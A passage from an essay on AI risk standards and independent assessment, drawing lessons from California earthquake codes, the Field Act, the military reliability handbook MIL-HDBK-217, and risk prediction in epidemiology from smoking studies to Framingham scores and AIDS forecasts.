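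The prospect of being quickly proved wrong by someone with a different interest therefore protected the engineers' judgement more than who employed them did. Employers had more influence where such proof came more slowly. In California, for example, engineers who designed for stronger shaking than the El Centro record showed could lose their jobs, and decades passed before new recordings proved them right.

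Some of the same protection exists for everyday AI failures. A business can try a model on its own work, count the errors and switch to a competitor. Brundage also expects insurers and large customers to demand audits, much as boiler insurers once sent inspectors. This works much less well for a catastrophe, because most of the victims would not be customers and there would be no run of earlier failures to show that a company's estimate of the risk was too low. The estimator's independence matters most in these cases, where nobody can check the estimate against outcomes.

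Evaluators have different rules about accepting support from AI companies and their employees. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of AI agents, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts substantial free use of their models. AVERI accepts donations from the companies' employees, provided they are not executives, and several developers have offered it free use of their models. It says no single donor provides most of its funds. Even if they refused all such support, both organisations would still need the companies' permission to see what happens inside them.

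Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments. German boiler owners did something like this from the 1860s, when they formed associations to inspect their boilers. Today's TÜV testing companies descend from those associations. A common fund would weaken the link between a company's payment and the assessment of its model. The companies would still share an interest in lenient assessors, so someone else should probably choose the assessors. Brundage and colleagues would add compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry.

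Professional qualifications are no substitute for such rules. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, employed many licensed accountants but still approved accounts that concealed large debts. In 2000, Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

A licence can strengthen the position of an employee who disagrees with an employer. A structural engineer can refuse to sign a drawing, and any engineer who signs it instead risks their own licence. The law does not require a safety researcher's signature before an AI company releases a model. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, but it does not give them the power to withhold approval. Licensing has not caught on among software developers either. American licensing boards introduced a professional engineering exam in software in 2013 and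 dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

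## Standards that helped and standards that misled

A licensed engineer's stamp on building plans means, among other things, that the design meets a written code. An AI safety researcher would have little to check a model against. Companies have published safety plans and standards bodies have published frameworks, but few of these documents specify how safe a model has to be or how to measure it.

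Standards can set several kinds of requirements. A design rule specifies the product itself, as the code for steam boilers did. A test method specifies how to measure something, so that two laboratories get comparable results from the same pump. Some standards do the same for estimates made on paper. A reporting rule specifies what people must record and whom they must tell. A numerical risk target sets the highest acceptable probability of a stated harm.

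California's first statewide earthquake rules and the US military's handbook for predicting electronic failures both began with poor numbers, yet the rules did good and the handbook misled people for decades. This is partly because a design rule that requires too little strength may still make buildings stronger than they were before. A method for estimating risk has no such side benefit, because people use it only for its answers.

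### Two percent

Designers can treat an earthquake as a steady sideways push, which codes express as a fraction of the building's weight. A push of 10 percent of the weight corresponds to a sideways acceleration of a tenth of gravity. Italian engineers proposed the first official figures in 1909, after an earthquake destroyed Messina. They studied three timber-framed buildings that had survived with little damage, and settled on a twelfth of the weight above for the first storey and an eighth for the next two. Japan adopted a tenth in 1924. Its engineers had estimated from an incomplete record that ground acceleration in Tokyo had reached three-tenths of gravity, and they divided by three because their rules already included a safety factor of about three. John Freeman traced the same one-tenth figure in draft Californian codes to opinion rather than seismometer measurements.

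California's own rules began after an earthquake in Santa Barbara in 1925. According to *Legislative Politics of California's Field Act*, the earthquake led to the first earthquake provisions in local codes, in Santa Barbara and Palo Alto, and to the state chamber of commerce's support for a statewide code. In 1927 building officials on the Pacific coast published a model code, the Uniform Building Code, with an appendix on earthquakes. The appendix specified 7.5 to 10 percent, depending on the soil, but cities were free to ignore it.

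The first compulsory statewide figure for ordinary buildings was much lower. The governor signed the Riley Act on 26 May 1933, eleven weeks after the Long Beach earthquake. The act, reproduced in *Seventy Years of the Riley Act* (Turner, 2004), required almost every new building to resist a sideways force of 2 percent of its design load, including people and contents, or a wind pressure of 20 pounds per square foot, whichever stressed the building more. The exemptions included rural houses.

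Suppose the Riley Act is applied to a two-storey building 150 feet long, 60 feet wide and 30 feet high, with a design load of 2.7 million pounds. The earthquake force is two percent of the load, or 54,000 pounds. At 20 pounds per square foot, the wind force is 90,000 pounds on a long wall and 36,000 on a short one. The earthquake force therefore determines the required strength only along the building's length, because the wind force is larger across its width.

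Instruments first recorded strong shaking in the year of the Riley Act. In 1940, instruments at El Centro recorded shaking of a third of gravity, about 16 times the act's 2 percent. Turner agrees that 2 percent was too low, but credits the act with making buildings perform markedly better in later earthquakes. Many builders had previously made no allowance for sideways force. After two students died at Long Beach, the coroner's inquest blamed poor mortar, bad workmanship and designs that "took no account of horizontal forces". Unreinforced brick could not meet even the 2 percent rule, so builders eventually stopped using it. About 25,000 older unreinforced brick buildings were still in use in 2004.

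The act also put local building departments in charge of enforcement and made violations a crime. From 1941, builders needed a permit and had to submit complete plans to get one. The 2 percent was a minimum that cities could exceed, and Los Angeles soon required 8 percent.

Turner, an engineer at the state's Seismic Safety Commission, gives the act only part of the credit. Most Californian buildings have wooden frames, which tend to survive shaking better than brick. The state has also added more than 10 million buildings since 1933, over six times as many as it had then. Even without the act, California's buildings would have been fairly new and mostly wooden.

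### How engineers corrected the codes

In 1943 Los Angeles began to vary the percentage with the number of storeys, because tall, flexible buildings sway slowly and usually undergo smaller accelerations. In 1959 the Structural Engineers Association of California published recommendations known as the Blue Book, which gave the sideways force V as

V = K × C × W

W is the building's weight. C equals 0.05/∛T, up to a maximum of 0.10, where T is the building's natural period, the time in seconds it takes to sway back and forth once. K depends on the type of structure and ranges from 0.67 for certain frames that can bend a long way without breaking to 1.33 for buildings that rely on load-bearing walls. If the period is one second, C is 0.05, so a building with such a frame has to resist a force equal to about 3.3 percent of its weight, and one with load-bearing walls about 6.7 percent.

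K roughly accounted for ductility in the formula. Engineers needed something like it because instruments had recorded shaking several times stronger than the codes assumed, yet many well-built structures had survived it. Researchers found that a building that yields without collapsing absorbs much of the energy, and that most buildings are stronger than their designers calculate. If the codes had required only "adequate" resistance, engineers would have had no discrepancy to explain.

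Los Angeles then used its building code to collect data. In EERI's *Connections*, George Housner recalls that John Monning of the city's building department proposed in about 1965 that owners of new buildings of ten storeys or more pay for three instruments each. The owners did not object, but structural engineers did, and Housner thought they were uneasy about instruments "spying on the engineers' handiwork". The city council approved the proposal, and about 60 buildings had instruments by the time of the 1971 San Fernando earthquake.

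The 1971 records showed that the forces in buildings were much larger than the code specified. University researchers had already calculated this, but practising engineers had been reluctant to believe them. In 1975 Los Angeles began to require that buildings of more than 16 storeys have a dynamic analysis, which calculates how the building will sway over time.

The San Fernando earthquake also prompted a new national design document, which engineers and researchers completed in 1978. They based it on shaking with a 10 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about once in 475 years on average. They advised against adopting it as a code until others had checked that it was practical and affordable. Engineers around the country tested it on sample designs, and the government published a revised version in 1985. According to *Seismic Building Codes in the U.S.*, a history by the federal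 disaster agency FEMA, the revised document had reached its tenth edition by 2020 and is the starting point for changes to American codes.

FEMA cites an estimate that thirty years of stricter earthquake design could save $7 billion a year in losses and add $600 million a year to construction costs. The savings are a projection by the National Institute of Building Sciences, which also hosts the council that develops the design provisions. Still, the costs would exceed the savings only if the projected savings were about twelve times too high.

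Some corrections came only after buildings had failed. The 1978 document let designers reduce the calculated forces for ductile structures, using factors the committee had chosen largely by judgement. Engineers regarded welded steel frames as among the most ductile structures, but the National Research Council timeline records brittle fractures in their connections after the 1994 Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles. Mistakes in old standards also persist in the buildings designed to them. A California inventory completed in 2002 found that 7,537 school buildings from before 1978 needed a detailed earthquake evaluation, although they were supposed to meet the strictest rules in the state.

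### Schools and their inspectors

Those strict rules came from the Field Act, which the governor signed a month after the Long Beach earthquake destroyed 70 schools. The earthquake struck shortly before six in the evening, when the classrooms were empty. The California Seismic Safety Commission's *The Field Act and its Relative Effectiveness in Reducing Earthquake Damage* (2009) found no Field Act school building that had collapsed in the 15 damaging earthquakes that followed.

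Higher design forces probably explain part of this, at least for the early schools. The first Field Act regulations required 10 percent for masonry buildings without frames and 2 to 5 percent for others, while the Riley Act required only 2 percent for most buildings. The gap in design rules has since narrowed, and the main difference now is the checking. Licensed structural engineers working for the state check the plans of every school. An approved inspector watches the construction continuously, while other buildings may get visits only at certain stages. Independent laboratories test the materials, and everyone from architect to contractor must report under penalty of perjury that the work complies. In 1995 the Structural Engineers Association of California attributed schools' good performance in earthquakes mostly to this kind of checking.

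The best evidence for the Field Act as a whole comes from a juvenile detention centre hit by the San Fernando earthquake. Its buildings shared a site and had the same architects, engineers and contractors, but the act covered only the school buildings. Those survived well, while the others suffered major damage. This is a single case, but the comparison rules out most other explanations.

Comparisons across many buildings are weaker evidence than they appear. In the 1952 Kern County earthquake, Field Act schools lost less than 1 percent of their value and older schools lost 50 percent, but most of the older schools had not been designed for earthquakes. After Northridge, inspectors declared 1.1 percent of public school buildings unsafe, compared with 3.6 percent of private ones. The public figure is a percentage of the estimated total number of buildings on the campuses, while the private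 figure is a percentage of only the buildings inspected. If inspectors went mainly to damaged private schools, the 3.6 percent is too high. The Commission also left out the costs and delays that the act causes.

The Field Act suggests that much of a standard's effect can come from the people who check compliance. Turkey had earthquake codes from the 1940s, but the 1999 Izmit earthquake still killed more than 16,000 people, largely because badly constructed buildings collapsed.

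### Predicting failures on paper

The American armed forces' first approach to reliability was sounder than their later one. In 1952 the Department of Defense set up the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE). Its 1957 report treated reliability as the probability that equipment will do its job for a stated time under stated conditions, a number that a contract could specify. The report recommended minimum figures for different types of equipment, and tests in which manufacturers ran sample units while heating, cooling and shaking them and switching them on and off.

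Testing a reliability claim against outcomes takes a long time. Suppose a buyer wants to reject radios with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 200 hours or less. If failures occur at a steady rate, radios with an MTBF of exactly 200 hours have a chance of e^(−600/200), or about 5 percent, of running for a combined 600 hours without a failure. The buyer can therefore run several sets for 600 hours in total and accept the design only if none fails. But even a design with an MTBF of 2,000 hours would have about a 26 percent chance of being rejected. For a required MTBF of 10,000 hours, the same test would take 30,000 combined hours.

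Designers also needed estimates before they had built anything to test. MIL-HDBK-217, a handbook that the Navy issued in the early 1960s, let them calculate a failure rate from a list of parts. Peter, Das and Pecht (2015), in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, an appendix to a National Research Council study, trace its history. The first edition gave simple failure rates fitted to field data, and the 1965 edition used the same rate, 0.4 failures per million hours, for every integrated circuit on a single chip. Later editions multiplied a base rate by adjustment factors. For one common type of transistor, the formula was

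λp = λb × πT × πR × πS × πQ × πE

Here λp is the predicted number of failures per million hours and λb is the base rate. The factors account for temperature, power rating, voltage stress, quality and environment. Suppose the base rate is 0.002 and the factors are 3, 1, 0.5, 2 and 10. The factors multiply to 30, so the predicted rate is 0.06. To estimate the rate for a whole device, the engineer adds up the rates of its parts. A device with a thousand such parts would have 60 failures per million hours, or a mean time between failures of about 16,700 hours.

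The formula assumes that a part of a given type, in a given environment, fails at the same rate throughout its life. Tests in the early 1960s suggested that failure rates in electronic systems fell with time, because defective parts failed first. Supporters of the handbook called these results anomalies, and one later alleged, without evidence, that contrary data were fraudulent. The formula's factors also group environments into broad categories such as "ground mobile", which don't distinguish vibration from repeated heating and cooling, although the two break solder joints in different ways.

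The handbook's poor assumptions mattered more because military contracts often required predictions based on it. A contractor with good test data of its own had little chance to use that data, and Peter and colleagues report that other sources of failure rates gradually disappeared. Researchers working on a rival approach, "physics of failure", held their first symposium in 1962. They worked out how heat, vibration or current would eventually break a particular part, but the people who revised the handbook rejected their models as too complex. In the late 1980s researchers developed models that needed details of chip manufacturing, such as how many defects a production line left. Manufacturers kept these details secret, so the new models did not get into the handbook either.

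The handbook could not keep up with electronics. Its model for memory chips covered chips of about 4,000 bits. When engineers extended it to 64,000-bit chips, it predicted a mean time between failures of 13 seconds. That error was obvious, and a revision patched the model in 1979, but an error of a factor of five would have been much harder to notice. The handbook typically took five to eight years to add an entry for a new type of device, and engineers had to use the closest older part in the meantime.

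### Nine radios

An Army study in 2013 compared predictions from the handbook and its descendants with MTBFs from tests and use for a range of military systems. The predicted MTBFs were 1.2 to 218 times as long as the demonstrated ones. For commercial and aviation equipment, the predictions were often too short. One aircraft's yaw damper, which steadies its side-to-side motion, averaged almost 56,000 hours between failures instead of the predicted 4,600. Users therefore could not correct the predictions by dividing them all by the same number.

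Some of the overestimates arose because the handbook covered only failures of parts. Two surveys found that by the 1990s parts caused about a fifth of failures in electronic systems, with the rest due to design, manufacturing, software and other causes. At that share, even a perfect prediction of part failures would overstate the system's MTBF by a factor of five. This does not account for an overestimate by a factor of 218, and it makes the underestimates more puzzling.

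An inaccurate prediction could still be useful if it ranked designs correctly. Peter and colleagues report the results of the Army's 1987 test of radios from nine vendors.

| Vendor | Predicted MTBF (hours) | Observed MTBF (hours) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 811 | 98 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 |
| D | 2,000 | 624 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 |
| H | 2,840 | 1,160 |
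| I | 3,080 | 3,612 |

The predicted MTBFs differ by less than a factor of four, while the observed ones differ by a factor of 135. Vendors D and E had the same prediction, but D's radio ran twelve times as long between failures as E's.

Peter and colleagues conclude that the predictions did not rank the vendors accurately, though the handbook did slightly better in the table than that suggests. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. When the nine radios are ranked by MTBF in each column, the squared differences between each radio's two ranks add up to 55.5, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 55.5/(9 × (9² − 1)) ≈ 0.54. Leaving out the tied pair, the vendor with the longer predicted MTBF was in fact better in 24 of the 35 possible pairs.

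With only nine radios, this correlation is weak evidence in either direction. If the predictions were worthless, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in seven. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 0.9, so the predictions could have been anything from slightly misleading to excellent. The 2013 study covered more systems and found that the predictions could not support comparisons between them, so the handbook probably ranked equipment poorly in general.

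Peter and colleagues work at a University of Maryland centre that has long promoted physics of failure, and some of the studies they cite are by Pecht himself. They acknowledge that their own approach needs detailed knowledge of how people will use the equipment, and that it is hard to combine many ways of failing into one figure for a system. But supporters of the handbook had conceded the main point. One wrote in 1990 that it was "not intended to predict field reliability". The Army eventually banned it from requests for bids. Even so, 80 percent of respondents to a 2008 Navy survey still used it, though it was last revised in 1995. It was familiar and cheap, and it required little expertise.

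The handbook lacked several conditions that had helped California improve its codes. Cities could require more than the 2 percent, but contracts discouraged engineers from using better data than the handbook's. Earthquakes tested buildings in public without anyone arranging a test, whereas a radio's failures came to light one at a time, often after the contract that relied on the prediction had been signed. The handbook's many factors also made its estimates look like measurements, while few people who knew where the 2 percent came from could have mistaken it for one.

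### Standards of evidence in epidemiology

Epidemiologists mostly needed rules for judging evidence. If workers exposed to a certain dust get more lung disease, the dust may be the cause, or the workers may also smoke more. In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine "viewpoints" for considering such an association. Five are its strength, whether different studies find it, whether the exposure came before the disease, whether more exposure brings more disease, and whether removing the exposure helps. The other four are specificity, biological plausibility, coherence with existing knowledge, and analogy.

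Hill refused to turn the viewpoints into a test and said that none of them could be required as a "sine qua non", though most epidemiologists would require that the exposure come before the disease. People have often used the list as a scorecard anyway, which works poorly when, for example, a real cause has a weak effect or nobody yet understands the biology.

Later standards concentrated on reporting. CONSORT, a checklist for randomised trials published in 1996, lists what researchers should report, including how they assigned patients to treatments and how many dropped out. STROBE, a similar checklist of 22 items for observational studies, followed in 2007. Neither checklist prescribes conclusions, so neither is likely to entrench a false theory. Complete reporting doesn't correct a bad study, but it makes one much easier to recognise. Reviewers have found that trials in journals that endorse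 CONSORT report more of what readers need, though many still leave things out.

### Management standards for AI

The best-known AI standards specify how a company should manage risk but let the company decide how much risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes a management system in which a company defines its role, sets objectives, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and keeps reviewing the results. Auditors can certify that a company follows the standard. The certificate is useful to a customer who wants to know whether someone at the company is responsible for managing risk, but two certified companies could reach very different risk estimates for the same model.

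The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST added guidance on generative AI in 2024. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares such documents with established practice in other industries and finds that most AI risk management standards were written for systems with one narrow purpose. These standards usually start from the product's intended use, which is reasonable for software that reads X-rays. A general-purpose model has no short list of uses, and other companies build it into products that its developer may never see.

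The European Union planned to go further. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the official European standards for high-risk systems is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they changed their procedures to finish sooner. Partly because of this delay, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which legislators had scheduled before anyone had agreed in detail how companies should comply.

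In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires companies to define tiers of risk, decide which are acceptable and justify the decision. They must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company proposes its own limits, and the AI Office can question its reasoning.

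### Capability thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, a model reaches the "high" threshold in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A company can test for this, at least roughly, before anyone is harmed.

But a capability is closer to a hazard than to a risk. The harm a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it, what else they would need, and how well the safeguards work. Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect the circumstances that make it likely. Safeguards are then harder to justify, because nobody has linked them to a particular way the harm could occur. The paper also describes attempts to improve the thresholds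 by modelling specific scenarios and dividing the risk into numerical tiers.

Other industries have numerical targets for the risk itself. Under American aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have such a failure about once in 33 years. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly make that decision in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals.

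The numbers in AI rules rarely measure probability. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26. These thresholds determine which models the rules apply to, and have no fixed relation to danger. OpenAI's framework describes the severe harms it covers as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state how improbable such an event has to be.

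Many developers instead judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. The baseline may be the company's previous model, a competitor's model or a world without AI, and Ziosi and colleagues found no agreement on which to use. If each new model is allowed to add 10 percent to the risk of the one before, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6 (1.1^10) even though each release meets the standard. Risk can accumulate in the same way across an industry if each company compares its models with its competitors' models.

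Writing a numerical target into law may be a mistake. If a regulator required a model's chance of causing a catastrophe to stay below one in a million a year, developers would soon submit calculations that met the limit, and nobody could check them against outcomes. With airliners, engineers can check much of the calculation because the parts are well studied and there is a long record of flights. AI developers would have a strong incentive to settle on a convenient method, much as defence contractors settled on the handbook.

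### Standardise now or wait

The case for standardising early is that companies are already releasing the models. If a regulator waits until the science is settled, developers will follow their own rules, which they can rewrite. Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Delay also postpones the data that would improve the standards, because results from different laboratories are hard to combine until the laboratories use the same definitions. California's engineers could not have written a good building code in 1933, but schools would have been less safe if the engineers had waited for the earthquake records of 1971.

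However, the urgency in 1933 came partly from the fact that owners were about to replace the buildings the earthquake had destroyed, and the new ones would stand for decades. Companies replace most AI models within a year or two, so they can correct a weak design rule fairly easily in the next generation. The main exception is models that people have already downloaded.

People who want to wait before setting AI standards can cite the handbook. Peter and colleagues attribute many of its faults to the military making the method standard before engineers understood how electronics degrade. AI changes faster than electronics did in the 1960s, and researchers disagree about more of the basics. A premature standard may also protect the companies that meet it, since they can tell a court or a customer that they did everything required. Established companies have the staff to sit on standards committees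 and may prefer rules that suit their existing methods.

These objections are strong against an official method for estimating risk, but much weaker against a reporting rule. If developers had to state which version of a model they tested, with what tools, how many attempts it had and how often it failed, the requirement would still be useful after researchers changed their minds about what the results mean. Minimum safeguards also seem reasonable now, if a regulator can raise them and someone independent checks that companies apply them. Experience with the Field Act suggests that checking may matter as much as the exact requirement.

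AI resembles the electronics the handbook covered much more than it resembles buildings. It changes quickly, its makers keep important data secret, and a system can fail for reasons that tests of its parts would miss. Current AI standards do less harm than the handbook did, mainly because few of them offer a risk estimate that people could mistake for a measurement. This could change once regulators, insurers and large customers begin to demand such estimates, as the Department of Defense did.

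A contract or a law could reduce the danger of entrenching a bad method by letting developers use any method, as long as they recorded their predictions before release, gave outsiders the means to count the failures afterwards, and published the predictions and the counts. Developers whose methods worked would then have evidence that they worked, and the others would find it harder to keep using theirs for fifty years.

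## Predicting common failures and diseases

Developers who publish their predictions will expose a bad method only if somebody properly compares the predictions with the outcomes. The outcomes have to be new, because anyone can adjust a method until it fits cases they already know. The comparison should also check calibration and discrimination separately. If a well-calibrated engineer gives each of 100 pumps a 20 percent chance of failing within a year, about 20 should fail. Discrimination is the ability to rank higher-risk cases above lower-risk ones.

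A method can rank risks well but estimate their probabilities badly, or the reverse. Suppose an engineer rates ten pumps at 50 percent, 55 percent and so on up to 95 percent, and only the two with the highest ratings fail. The ranking was perfect, but the probabilities add up to 7.25, so the engineer expected about seven failures instead of two. A colleague who knows only that one pump in five failed in earlier years might rate every pump at 20 percent. Those ratings would be perfectly calibrated, but they wouldn't tell the owner which pumps to replace.

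The colleague's rule is a simple baseline, and a method that cannot beat such a baseline is of little use. A common way to compare the two is to count a failure as 1 and a survival as 0, then average the squared differences between these outcomes and the stated probabilities. Lower scores are better, and the colleague's 0.16 beats the engineer's 0.376. If the engineer's ratings were also too high in other years, the engineer could lower them all and keep the ranking. Poor discrimination is harder to correct, because doing so usually requires new information about the pumps.

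### Smoking and lung cancer

Deaths attributed to lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. According to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, people thought better diagnosis or car exhaust explained the increase. Two German studies had found in 1939 and 1943 that most lung cancer patients smoked, but few English-speaking researchers cited them until much later.

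In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), the physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill compared the smoking histories of 649 men with lung cancer and 649 men of similar ages who were in hospital with other illnesses. A smoker was anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year, according to *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer (0.3 percent) were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others (4.2 percent). Smokers therefore outnumbered non-smokers by about 324 to 1 in the first group and 23 to 1 in the second. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 14, which for a rare disease is roughly how many times as likely smokers are to get it as non-smokers.

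Doll and Hill checked whether the men with lung cancer had exaggerated their smoking or the interviewers had pressed them harder. Some patients interviewed as lung cancer cases turned out to have something else, and their smoking habits resembled those of the comparison group. But many scientists were still unconvinced, and Thun (2005), in *When truth is unwelcome*, quotes Doll's surprise at their "great reluctance" to accept the result.

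Doll and Hill then tested the link by asking doctors about their smoking and following them through death certificates. At the end of October 1951 they sent a short questionnaire to every doctor on the British Medical Register who lived in the country. Usable replies came from 34,440 men, about 69 percent of the male doctors then alive, according to the twenty-year report, *Mortality in relation to smoking*. These men described their smoking before anyone knew who would get lung cancer, so the diagnosis could not affect their answers.

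By 1954, 36 of the men aged 35 and over in Doll and Hill's study had died of lung cancer, and none of them was a non-smoker. In their 1956 report, the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 among non-smokers and 1.66 among men who smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, or about 24 times as high. Doll and Hill had guessed from the hospital interviews that the ratio might be about 50. They had ranked the groups correctly but overestimated the ratio by a factor of about two. The 1956 rate for non-smokers was based on very few deaths, but later reports with many more deaths found a similar ratio.

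The statistician Ronald Fisher, who advised the tobacco industry, suggested that the same genes might make people want to smoke and make them prone to cancer. Following people over time does not rule this out, because they still choose whether to smoke. But many of the doctors gave up smoking during the study, and lung cancer became relatively less common among the doctors while other cancers did not. Genes could explain why people who quit get less cancer than people who don't, but hardly a fall across the whole group, whose genes had not changed.

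*Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) compared the doctors' deaths over fifty years with an international agency's list of cancers that smoking can cause. Of the 13 types on the list that affect men, 11 were significantly related to smoking among the doctors. The agency had too little evidence to judge another 13 types, and the 638 deaths from these, taken together, showed no relation to smoking. The agency already knew the study's earlier results, so the test was not completely independent. Still, it suggests that smokers were not simply unhealthy people who died more often of everything.

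### Heart disease in Framingham and elsewhere

Doll and Hill could say that smokers were at much higher risk, but a doctor also wants to know the risk to a particular patient. In 1948 US government researchers began to follow 5,209 adults in Framingham, Massachusetts, examining them every two years and recording who developed heart disease. They eventually combined age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes into a score for the chance of heart disease over the next ten years. In simplified form, the calculation is

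risk = 1 − S^m

S is the share of people with average risk factors who stay free of heart disease for ten years, and m is a person's risk at any moment divided by the risk for someone with average risk factors. If S is 0.90 and m is 2, the person's ten-year risk is 1 − 0.90² = 19 percent. In a healthier population where S is 0.97, the same person's risk is about 6 percent.

When researchers tried the score on other populations, it had much the same fault as the engineer's pump ratings. In six other American study populations, it worked reasonably well for black and white men and women, but overestimated the risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Among middle-aged British men followed from around 1980, the score predicted that 16.0 percent would have heart disease within ten years, and 10.2 percent did. In a large Chinese study, the tenth of men with the highest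 scores had a predicted risk of about 20 percent, but an actual risk of about 3 percent. The score still ranked people in China fairly well, and most of the error disappeared when the researchers replaced S and the average risk factors with local values. The multipliers for blood pressure or smoking applied to other populations much better than the underlying rate of disease did.

The underlying rate also changed over time. Deaths from heart disease have fallen steeply in rich countries since the late 1960s, as people smoked less and doctors treated high blood pressure and cholesterol. A score built on people who were middle-aged in the 1970s therefore tends to overestimate risk today. Some of the overestimate results from using the score, because a doctor who sees a high score may prescribe a statin that prevents the predicted heart attack.

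In 2007, British researchers replaced the Framingham score with QRISK, which they built from the records of about 1.3 million patients and which accounts for neighbourhood poverty. When they tested both scores on patients from other practices, QRISK overestimated risk by 0.4 percent and Framingham by 35 percent. The test slightly favoured QRISK because all the practices used the same record-keeping software, but an independent team later confirmed that QRISK did better.

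The United States took longer. A new set of equations in 2013 drew on several study populations, yet overestimated risk by well over half in a more recent one. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations of 2023 were developed from the records of more than 3 million people and tested on a similar number of others. They put the average American adult's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke at about 4 percent, compared with about 8 percent under the 2013 equations. Predicted and observed rates now agree fairly well, but discrimination has improved much less. Given one patient who later developed cardiovascular disease and one who did not, PREVENT scores the first higher a little under 80 percent of the time, about as often as older scores did.

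### A bell curve for AIDS

William Farr, who compiled England's death records, noticed in 1840 that epidemics tend to rise and fall in a roughly symmetrical pattern. *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic* describes how Farr used this pattern in 1866 to forecast the end of a cattle plague when cases were still increasing, but by a smaller ratio in each four-week period. The plague ended, but Parliament had also just made farmers slaughter infected cattle, so it is hard to judge how good the forecast was.

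In 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir of the University of Southern California applied Farr's law to AIDS in the United States. Langmuir had founded the CDC's Epidemic Intelligence Service. They fitted a bell curve to the yearly cases from 1982 to 1987, and the fit was close. The curve peaked in late 1988 and implied a total of about 200,000 cases.

The calculation is easy to reproduce. The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990) gives 19,333 AIDS cases in 1987 and a projection of 21,978 for 1988, which is 1.137 times as many. Under Farr's law, this ratio is multiplied by the same constant each year, which Bregman and Langmuir put at 0.8647. The ratio for 1989 is therefore 1.137 × 0.8647 = 0.983, so projected cases begin to fall that year and reach 921 in 1995.

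The table compares this projection with *AIDS cases and deaths, by year and age group*, a count of diagnoses in adults and adolescents up to the end of 1999. The newspaper printed the projections for 1988 to 1990, and the later ones follow from the same rule.

| Year | Projected cases | Cases later counted |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1988 | 21,978 | 35,447 |
| 1989 | 21,604 | 42,674 |
| 1990 | 18,363 | 48,634 |
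| 1991 | about 13,500 | 59,660 |
| 1992 | about 8,600 | 78,530 |
| 1993 | about 4,700 | 78,834 |

The total number of reported AIDS cases passed 200,000 less than two years after the paper appeared. CDC's *The Second 100,000 Cases of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome* gives 206,392 by the end of 1991. CDC's *First 500,000 AIDS Cases* gives 501,310 by October 1995, and its *HIV Disease, Stage 3 (AIDS)* (2025) lists 1,366,381 by the end of 2023.

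Some of the gap is not Bregman and Langmuir's fault, because the CDC broadened its definition of AIDS in late 1987 and again in 1993. Doctors also report cases late, and the count for 1987 eventually rose from 19,333 to more than 28,000. But the method would have failed even with better data. When the same curve is fitted to the later counts for 1982 to 1987, it peaks in about 1989, while actual diagnoses more than doubled between 1987 and 1991.

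Many different curves would have fitted the past data about as well, so a close fit did not show that the forecast was right. Bregman and Langmuir fitted a bell curve, which is determined by its height, width and peak date, to six data points. All six came from the rising side, so the falling side came entirely from their assumption of symmetry. Rothenberg (1993), in *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold*, shows how much the choice of curve matters. A straight line through the American data up to 1984 gives 11,068 cases by the end of 1992 and an exponential curve gives 9,311,202, while the provisional count was 284,840.

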